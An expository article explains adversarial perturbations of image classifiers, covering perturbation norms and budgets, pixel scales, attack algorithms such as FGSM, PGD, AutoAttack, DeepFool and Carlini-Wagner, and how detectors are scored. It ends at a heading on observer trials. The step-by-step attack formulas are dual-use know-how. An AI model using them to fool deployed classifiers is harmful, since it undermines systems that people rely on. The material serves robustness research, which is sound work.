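# Norm-bounded adversarial perturbations and whether their effects can be detected inside neural networks

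## Images, networks and limits on how much a pixel may change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. With images, the alteration is usually slight. An attacker computes a faint pattern of pixel changes and adds it to a picture that a neural network classified correctly, and the network then returns a different class. The pattern is the *perturbation*, the original picture is the *clean image*, and their sum is the *attacked image*. Researchers limit the size of the perturbation to a maximum called the *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon).

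A network classifies an image in many intermediate steps, and each step produces numbers that an engineer can inspect. A *detector* is a rule or model that labels an input as clean or attacked, and many detectors use those intermediate numbers. Raising the limit on pixel changes makes the classifier easier to fool, but the attack may also leave a larger trace inside the network, and the trace may be clearer in some layers than in others. The evidence on this is hard to compare because researchers measure the size of a perturbation in several ways and on several pixel scales, so the same reported ε can stand for very different changes.

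Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the earliest known cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker can compute such inputs from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error changes with each pixel. One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a label of their choosing, and for every image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel (where black to white is 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about fifteen times stronger made the digits hardly readable,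 but the network still classified about half of them correctly. This suggests that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that a single gradient computation is enough to find an adversarial example, and argued that many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output when they all push it the same way.

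### From pixels to a class

A computer stores a grey image as one number per pixel and a colour image as three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Like most of the field, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write an image of height h and width w as a single vector, with hw entries if it is grey and 3hw if it is in colour. An MNIST digit is 28×28 pixels, so its vector has 784 entries. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, and each image is 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 entries. ImageNet, a large benchmark with 1,000 classes, has photographs of varying sizes, but networks commonly take them in at 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 entries.

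The classifier is a chain of layers. In the simplest classifiers, each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector of biases, and applies a non-linear function to every entry. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers, called the layer's *activations*, are the input to the next layer. *Early layers* are those near the image, and *late layers* are those near the final classification. Many modern networks also have connections that skip layers, but a chain is still an adequate description of them.

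The last layer outputs one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier then returns the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. An attack therefore succeeds when the logit of any wrong class exceeds that of the correct class. The predicted class alone is not enough to determine the margin, which may be small or large.

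### Four ways to measure a change

Write x for the clean image and δ for the perturbation, so that the attacked image is x + δ. Four measures of the size of δ are in common use:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, maxᵢ |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of Σ δᵢ².
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that changed at all. (It is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same.)

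Suppose a perturbation raises one value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its ℓ∞ norm is 0.04, its ℓ2 norm 0.05, its ℓ1 norm 0.07 and its ℓ0 norm 2. For colour images, some authors calculate the ℓ0 norm by counting changed values and others by counting changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed.

An attack is allowed if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the stated norm. Under ℓ∞, the permitted images form a box around the original, because each value may move up or down by up to ε independently of the others. Under ℓ2, they form a ball, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred ℓ∞ because a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the image format to record, and limiting each value separately captures that requirement directly. An ordinary digital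 image stores each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and discards anything finer.

None of these norms models human eyesight, and the people who use them mostly admit this. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this way of limiting the attacker "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They still defend it, arguing that it is precise enough to test and that a classifier which fails under such narrow limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

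### Pixel scales

An ε can be interpreted only if the scale of the pixels is known. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists the conventions in use: whole numbers from 0 to 255, real numbers from 0 to 1, from −0.5 to 0.5 or from −1 to 1, and several kinds of normalisation that depend on the training data. A change of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale is 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale and 0.063 on the −1 to 1 scale. The most common normalisation subtracts the mean of the training data and divides by its standard deviation σ. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the difference between two images, but dividing by σ turns ε into ε/σ. If σ is 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, the same change becomes 0.125. If red, green and blue each have their own σ, a single ε on the original scale becomes three values, one for each channel.

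Goodfellow and colleagues give ε as 0.007 for ImageNet, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for MNIST, but these values are on different scales and can't be compared directly. The 0.007 is one step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers, whereas one step on a 0 to 1 scale is 0.004. The 0.1 applies to images preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Only the 0.25 is a fraction of the distance from black to white.

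There are simple remedies. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks, divides every value by the width of the permitted pixel range before computing a distance. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, defines its budgets on the raw 0 to 1 scale and converts them when the model takes standardised inputs. Most authors now write ℓ∞ budgets as fractions of 255 on the 0 to 1 scale, so 8/255 means eight grey levels.

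### The usual budgets, and what they allow

The budgets have become conventional. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public ranking of classifiers built to resist attack, uses ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. These figures come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true class of the image should stay the same. Classifiers are scored by *robust accuracy*, the share of test images they get right under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run several strong attacks to get an upper bound. Some papers change the budget to suit the images. *SORA* (2026), on faster ways of training resistant networks, keeps 8/255 for most datasets but uses 3/255 for grey images of tissue, because a larger perturbation might change what the image shows.

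If all n values of an image change by the full ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of ε√n and an ℓ1 norm of εn. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the ℓ2 norm is 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74.

| Budget on the 0 to 1 scale | CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) | ImageNet image (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 4/255: greatest ℓ2 length | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255: greatest ℓ2 length | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255: greatest ℓ1 sum | 96 | 4,722 |
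| ℓ2 0.5 spread evenly: change per value | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |

The two CIFAR-10 budgets are thus far from equivalent. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm up to three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with the ℓ2 budget can concentrate the change, either by moving 254 values by 8/255 each and leaving some 2,800 untouched, or by moving one value by half its range, which would exceed the ℓ∞ limit.

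Image size matters as much as the norm. The ImageNet image has 49 times as many values, so the same ℓ∞ limit allows 7 times the ℓ2 length and 49 times the ℓ1 sum. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over it, changes each value by a third of a grey level, and saving the image at 8 bits would erase the change. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) avoids this problem for ℓ1 by setting the budget as an average change per value, b. The total allowed for a colour image of height h and width w is then 3hwb, which grows with the image.

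All these figures are upper limits, and actual attacks often stay well below them. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured the perturbations that reached their networks on MNIST. At ε = 8/255, the greatest possible ℓ2 length for a digit is 0.88. An attack that tries to change every pixel by the full ε averaged 0.67, because a pixel that is already black cannot go darker. Another attack with the same ε changes only the most influential pixel by the full amount and the others in proportion to their influence, and it averaged 0.16. The first attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23 percentage points, and the second lowered it by 5.5. Two papers that both report an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can therefore have tested perturbations whose ℓ2 lengths differ by a factor of four.

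Rounding can shrink a perturbation further. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) checked 120,000 attacked images after saving them at 8 bits. The largest change was exactly 8/255, as intended, but 6.1% of the files were identical to their clean originals, nearly all because rounding had removed the change. If a test counted these files as attacked, a detector that correctly found no perturbation in them would be scored as wrong.

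### What the attacker wants and knows

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the network predicts the particular wrong class the attacker chose in advance.

An attacker with *white-box* access knows the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute exact gradients. An attacker with *black-box* access can only submit images and see the outputs. NIST distinguishes attackers who receive confidence scores from those who receive only the final label, and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker may also train a substitute network, attack it with white-box access, and submit the resulting images to the real network. This often works because images altered to cause errors in one network tend to cause errors in others.

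An attacker may know the classifier without knowing the detector. The attacker computes a *fixed attack* against the classifier alone. An *informed attacker* also takes the detector into account, and looks for a perturbation that fools the classifier and evades the detector.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels, and recomputing the attacks as the network changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, a minimum over a maximum. For each training image, the attack searches for the permitted δ that maximizes the error, and training then adjusts the weights to minimize that worst error. A network trained this way is called an *adversarially trained network*, and one trained only on clean images is called a *standard network*.

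The method works in part, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack at ℓ∞ 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 resistant models from the RobustBench ranking, and the best on CIFAR-10 at that budget reached 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. Compared with standard networks of the same or similar design, the resistant models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 3.5 points at ℓ2 0.5. The smaller loss at ℓ2 fits the arithmetic above, in which the ℓ2 budget is much tighter.

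### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each image a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean images that the detector flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of attacked images that it misses. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other. The ROC curve plots the share of attacked images caught against the false positive rate at every threshold, and Carlini and colleagues recommend such a curve for any defence that rejects suspicious inputs.

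The area under that curve, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false alarm rates. A detector that ranks 90% of attacked images above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image has an AUROC of 0.9, and it catches 90% of attacks without any false alarms. A detector that ranks 10% of clean images above every attacked image and the other 90% below every attacked image also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches no attacks until its operator accepts false alarms on 10% of clean images.

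F1 depends on the threshold and on the share of test images that are attacked. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are attacked) and recall (the share of attacked images that the detector flags). On 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% flags 50 clean images and 900 attacked ones, for an F1 of 0.92. On 1,000 clean images and only 10 attacked ones, the same detector flags 50 and 9, and its F1 falls to 0.26. Published tests often use equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a far higher share of attacks than most deployed systems would receive.

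## How the attacks are computed

Computing an adversarial image involves a trade-off between the size of the perturbation and the size of the classifier's error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) sorts attacks by which of the two they fix in advance. A *budget-limited attack* fixes the maximum perturbation size, ε, and makes the error as large as it can within that limit. A *minimum-size attack* looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, even by a narrow margin.

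Nearly all of these algorithms use the gradient of a *loss*, J(x, y), which measures the network's error on an image x whose correct class is y. The loss is usually the cross-entropy −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to y. A forward pass through the layers computes the loss, and a backward pass computes its gradient. Training uses the same two passes to adjust the weights, but an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

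### The best single step

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the clean image. Close to that image, the loss is almost a linear function of the perturbation:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can lie between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so an attacker can maximise each term gᵢδᵢ separately. Each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(g), which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁.

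An ℓ2 limit applies to all the entries of δ together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is therefore the normalised gradient scaled by ε, δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. It changes each pixel in proportion to that pixel's influence on the loss, whereas the sign step changes every pixel by the same amount, even those with almost no influence.

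A classifier with two inputs shows the difference. Let f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b, with one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative, and take an image where f = 1. The attacker has to bring this value, the margin, below zero. The weights (3, −4) have an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ1 norm of 7. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r can lower the margin by at most 5r, so the shortest one that reaches the boundary has length 1/5, or 0.2. A perturbation whose largest entry has absolute value r can lower the margin by at most 7r, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary is 1/7. A sign step with ε = 0.3 lowers the margin by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, which takes f from 1 to −1.1.

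| Rule | Perturbation | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ2 change | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ change | (−0.143, 0.143) | 0.143 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Smallest ℓ1 change | (0, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ℓ2 step with ε = 0.3 | (−0.18, 0.24) | 0.24 | 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Sign step with ε = 0.3 | (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.42 | −1.1 |

For a linear classifier these answers are exact. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the sign step to a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, which raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. They point out that many tiny changes add up. With n weights of average size m, the sign step changes the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while ε stays the same. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its expected contribution to the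 weighted sum is zero.

### Attacks that work within a budget

The *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, applies the sign step once to a neural network:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

FGSM has no stopping rule, and it returns the altered image whether or not the network misclassifies it. A network is only approximately linear, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets from 2 to 128 grey levels. The network's accuracy halved at the smallest budgets, then barely changed until the budget reached 32. It approached zero only near 128, where the noise had destroyed the content of the picture.

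Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. In their *basic iterative method*, the update is

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

where Clip returns every value to within ε of the original and to the valid range of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 3 must stay between 0 and 11. The step α was one grey level, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 steps for ε = 8. They chose this number so that the image could reach the edge of the permitted box. The iterative method did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48, but larger budgets did not improve it.

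For a targeted attack, the same procedure lowers the loss of the chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss of the correct one. Kurakin and colleagues chose the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, is the general form of this method. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point inside the permitted set, and after every step they project the perturbation back onto that set, replacing it with the nearest permitted one. Under ℓ∞, projection clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε. Under ℓ2, it leaves the perturbation unchanged if its length is at most ε, and otherwise multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂. For example, if δ = (0.3, 0.4) and ε = 0.25, the ℓ∞ projection gives (0.25, 0.25), which points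 in a new direction, while the ℓ2 projection gives (0.15, 0.20), which keeps the original direction. The steps use the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞ and the normalised gradient for ℓ2. In both cases the attack also clips the image to the valid pixel range.

PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps, so it keeps raising the loss after the network first misclassifies the image. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levels off quickly. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and got nearly the same final loss every time, but the perturbations pointed in directions close to 90° apart and were about as far from one another as random points in the box of allowed perturbations. Since a single image has a great many different perturbations of about equal strength within the same budget, a detector is unlikely to be able to recognise attacks by a fixed pattern of pixels.

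#### AutoAttack

A badly tuned PGD attack makes a network look safer than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common causes, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically. The step size starts at 2ε, and APGD checks progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement to prevent abrupt changes of direction.

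The loss turned out to matter more than the step size. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

where z are the logits. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every pᵢ is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class correct, the factor p_y − 1 is −0.33. Multiply the logits by ten, which changes no prediction, and the factor becomes −0.00005. In a more extreme case the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has nothing to follow even though adversarial images may be close by. Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy with the *difference of logits ratio*, or DLR:

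DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The DLR loss in the example is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average accuracy under attack with the cross-entropy loss was 54.8% for the most successful fixed-step PGD and 54.0% for APGD. With the DLR loss, APGD reduced average accuracy to 48.5%.

*AutoAttack* combines four attacks with fixed settings:

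- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted.
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss, run against nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a minimum-size attack, also run against nine classes.
- The Square attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. They are combined because each can fail badly on its own. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.5%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to 0%. On another, FAB had no effect, while the Square attack lowered accuracy from 79% to 20%. In 2020, Croce and Hein applied the ensemble to 49 published defences. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13.

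#### The Square attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that uses random search and needs only the network's scores for each class. The ℓ∞ version begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at +ε or −ε in every colour channel. At each step it picks a randomly placed square and changes the perturbation inside it by +2ε or −2ε, with one sign per channel. Clipping then returns every value to +ε or −ε. The attack keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The ℓ2 version erases the perturbation in one window and uses the freed ℓ2 norm to enlarge the perturbation in another, so that the total norm remains ε.

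Unlike PGD, this attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, to limit the number of queries. The wrong class therefore often leads by only a small margin. The perturbation is still large, because the attack uses almost the maximum allowed size from the first step.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

*DeepFool* repeats the two-input calculation on a neural network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replace the network at each step with its linear approximation, find the nearest class boundary and move the image to it. For each wrong class k, let dₖ be the amount by which the current class leads k, and let wₖ be the gradient of the logit of k minus the gradient of the current class's logit. The estimated ℓ2 distance to the boundary with k is dₖ/‖wₖ‖₂. The attack chooses the class with the smallest distance and moves by

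r = (dₖ/‖wₖ‖₂²)·wₖ

DeepFool then repeats the calculation at the new point and stops when the predicted class changes. The steps tend to end on the boundary itself, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. In the two-input example, this takes one step and gives a perturbation of length 0.204 and a margin of −0.02. For ℓ∞, the distance is dₖ/‖wₖ‖₁ and the step is that distance times sign(wₖ). DeepFool always steps toward the boundary it estimates to be nearest, and it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

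On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, and most of those images needed a smaller one. Still, it shows that successful attacks on the same network can differ greatly in size.

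The *Carlini–Wagner attack* puts both aims into one formula. Carlini and Wagner choose a target class t and minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the target class's score approaches the highest score among the other classes, and with κ = 0 it stops falling once the two are equal. The constant c sets the balance between the terms. If c is too small, the class never changes, and if it is too large, the second term dominates the search and the resulting perturbation is larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works, and in their comparison of loss functions they allowed 20 values of c and 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep pixels between 0 and 1 without clipping, they write the attacked image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w,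 which can take any value.

The setting κ controls how far the target class's logit must exceed every other class's logit. At κ = 10, for example, the formula rewards a larger perturbation until this gap reaches 10. If the margin in the two-input example is a difference of logits, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation has length (1 + κ)/5, which is 0.2 for κ = 0 and 0.4 for κ = 1. Papers that report the Carlini–Wagner attack with different values of κ may therefore have tested perturbations of very different sizes.

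Rounding pixel values to 8 bits can erase very small changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore round their images and, if this weakens the attack, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. In one extreme case, they made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. A test that skips the rounding may include images that an ordinary image file can't store.

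Like DeepFool, *FAB* (Fast Adaptive Boundary) approximates the class boundary by a flat surface and moves to it, but it biases each step towards the clean image. After a success, it moves part of the way back and searches again. It runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the closest adversarial image it has found. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) gives versions for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Croce and Hein left FAB out when they tested classifiers with a random component, because its results lie so close to the boundary that a slight variation in the classifier would probably undo the misclassification.

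Sparse attacks, which limit the ℓ0 norm, need other methods because a count of changed pixels has no useful gradient. JSMA, an early example, changes the most influential pixels a few at a time until the class changes or the count passes a limit. Carlini and Wagner run their ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time excluding the pixels that contributed least, until changing the remaining pixels is no longer enough to fool the network. PGD can also run under an ℓ0 limit if it keeps only the largest changes after each step, but *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports that this version tends to get stuck. Its own attack uses separate variables for how much each pixel changes and which pixels change. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with the smooth sum Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ). With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 of a pixel and a change of 0.001 counts as 0.001, so gradient steps can push small changes to zero.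 The attack alternates between finding a misclassification and reducing the sum.

### How much of the budget an attack uses

Budget-limited attacks tend to use all of ε because, in the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁ or ε‖g‖₂. A larger perturbation therefore always appears to raise the loss further, even after the class has changed. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have the value +ε or −ε at every pixel, except where a pixel is too close to black or white to move that far. The resulting misclassifications also tend to have high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network using FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, it misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

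A minimum-size attack ends just across the decision boundary, where the two leading classes are almost tied. Its perturbation is as small as the algorithm can make it, and the size differs from image to image. A detector therefore has less change to find in the internal layers than with a budget-limited attack, but it can look for the unusually close tie in the output. The larger perturbation of a budget-limited attack may produce an output that looks like an ordinary confident prediction.

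A researcher who wants to know how detection changes with ε can run PGD at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and compare the results. This isn't possible with DeepFool, because the attack itself determines the size of each perturbation. Papers on minimum-size attacks usually report the mean or median size, and the median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. With Carlini–Wagner, a researcher can get larger perturbations by raising κ, which sets how strongly the network must misclassify the input and so affects the size only indirectly.

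AutoAttack combines attacks from both families. Two of its parts raise the loss within the budget, FAB minimises the perturbation, and the Square attack fills the budget but stops at the first error. A set of images labelled "AutoAttack, ε = 8/255" can therefore contain perturbations much smaller than 8/255, depending on which part produced each image. Researchers also treat failed attacks differently. Kurakin and colleagues use "adversarial" for every image their methods produce, even if the network still classifies it correctly, while others keep only the images that the network misclassifies. At small budgets, where many attacks fail, the two conventions can give very different test sets.

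### Attacks aimed at an internal layer

All the attacks so far push on the network's output, and the changes in earlier layers are a by-product. An attacker can also aim at an earlier layer directly. Sabour and colleagues showed in 2015 how to make one image resemble another inside the network. They took a source image and a guide image, usually of something else, and altered the source until its activations at a chosen layer were close to those of the guide. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the objective as

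minimise ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(x_guide)‖₂², subject to ‖x′ − x_source‖∞ < ε

where φₖ(x) stands for the activations of layer k. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses the same squared distance, but allows the attacker to specify any set of activations as the target, whether or not they come from a real image. It follows the gradient of the distance either in one step of adjustable length or in many small ones.

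Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, wanted images computed on one network to fool others. They start with an adversarial image x′ from an ordinary attack and record how it changes the activations of layer l, Δ′ = F_l(x′) − F_l(x). They then search for a new image x″ whose own change, Δ″, has the largest possible dot product with Δ′, which rewards a change that is both large and in the same direction. After each sign step, they clip the image to the ℓ∞ budget. They reason that ε limits the perturbation in the pixels but not the change it causes at layer l, so they can increase that change without making the image look any different.

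Carlini–Wagner images computed on one CIFAR-10 network left a second network with 85.4% accuracy. When Huang and colleagues used those images as the starting direction for the new attack, the second network's accuracy fell to 41.7%. A perturbation that barely crosses one network's decision boundary is unlikely to cross another's, and the new attack strengthened the perturbation at a layer where the two networks presumably have more in common.

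Huang and colleagues also measured the *disturbance* at every layer, defined as ‖Δ″‖₂/‖Δ′‖₂, for each choice of target layer. The disturbance peaked at different depths for different target layers. The images that transferred best were typically those with the latest peak, which for ResNet18 came from targeting layer 4 (layers are numbered 0 to 6).

Both kinds of attack complicate any claim about where adversarial perturbations show up inside a network. Two perturbations with the same ℓ∞ norm, computed for the same image and network, can have their main effect in different layers, depending on which layer the attacker chose. They may also differ in how detectable they are. The Intermediate Level Attack increases the change in activations at its chosen layer, whereas Sabour and colleagues' method makes the activations resemble those of a real image, so a detector that checks that layer for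 unusual values may find none.

### Which attacks are strongest now

Attack papers usually report that the new method beats the old ones, but they use different networks, numbers of steps and measures of success. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to remove these differences. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks, some standard and some built to resist attack. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. They recorded the smallest successful perturbation for every image.

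To compare the two families, they ran each budget-limited attack at different values of ε and took the smallest that worked, which made it a minimum-size attack. They then plotted each network's accuracy against ε. A strong attack makes this curve fall early, which leaves a large area above it. The *optimality* score divides that area by the area for the best known result, which combines the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. Suppose a network has perfect clean accuracy and the best known result brings it down steadily to zero at ε = 1, so the area above the curve is 0.5. An attack that leaves an area of 0.4 scores 0.4/0.5, or 80%. Because the best known result comes from existing attacks, smaller perturbations may still exist even when an attack scores near 100%.

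| Norm | Highest score on CIFAR-10 | Highest score on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD with targets, 97.6% | APGD with targets, 99.2% |

DDN adjusts direction and length separately, shortening the perturbation after each success and lengthening it after each failure. PDPGD, also a gradient method, treats the size limit as part of the optimisation. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise discard its size, and none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size.

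Some of the best-known attacks did poorly. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, FGSM scored 62.9%, the Carlini–Wagner attack 62.5% and one version of DeepFool 46.8%. A detector that catches images from these attacks has been tested on perturbations often much larger than an attacker needs.

An attack's strength depends on its implementation as well as its algorithm. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in ART, a widely used library, scored 26%. The ART version restarted the attack five times by default instead of once, and ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. For ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original code scored only 39.1%, while the version in the library AdvLib, which uses the DLR loss by default instead of the cross-entropy, scored 97%. Naming only "APGD" in a paper therefore doesn't give readers enough information to judge how strong the attack was.

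*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) again ranks σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the strongest attacks, but it draws on the same experiments. AutoAttack is still the usual test of a resistant network. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it as the standard, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 images per network. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Margin Decomposition did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. On such networks, the gradient of one part of the loss can outweigh the rest and send the usual attacks in a poor direction.

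## What people notice at each perturbation size

Many researchers keep ε small so that people won't notice the change, but few test whether they do. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured attacks with a pixel norm. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception.

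### Trials with observers

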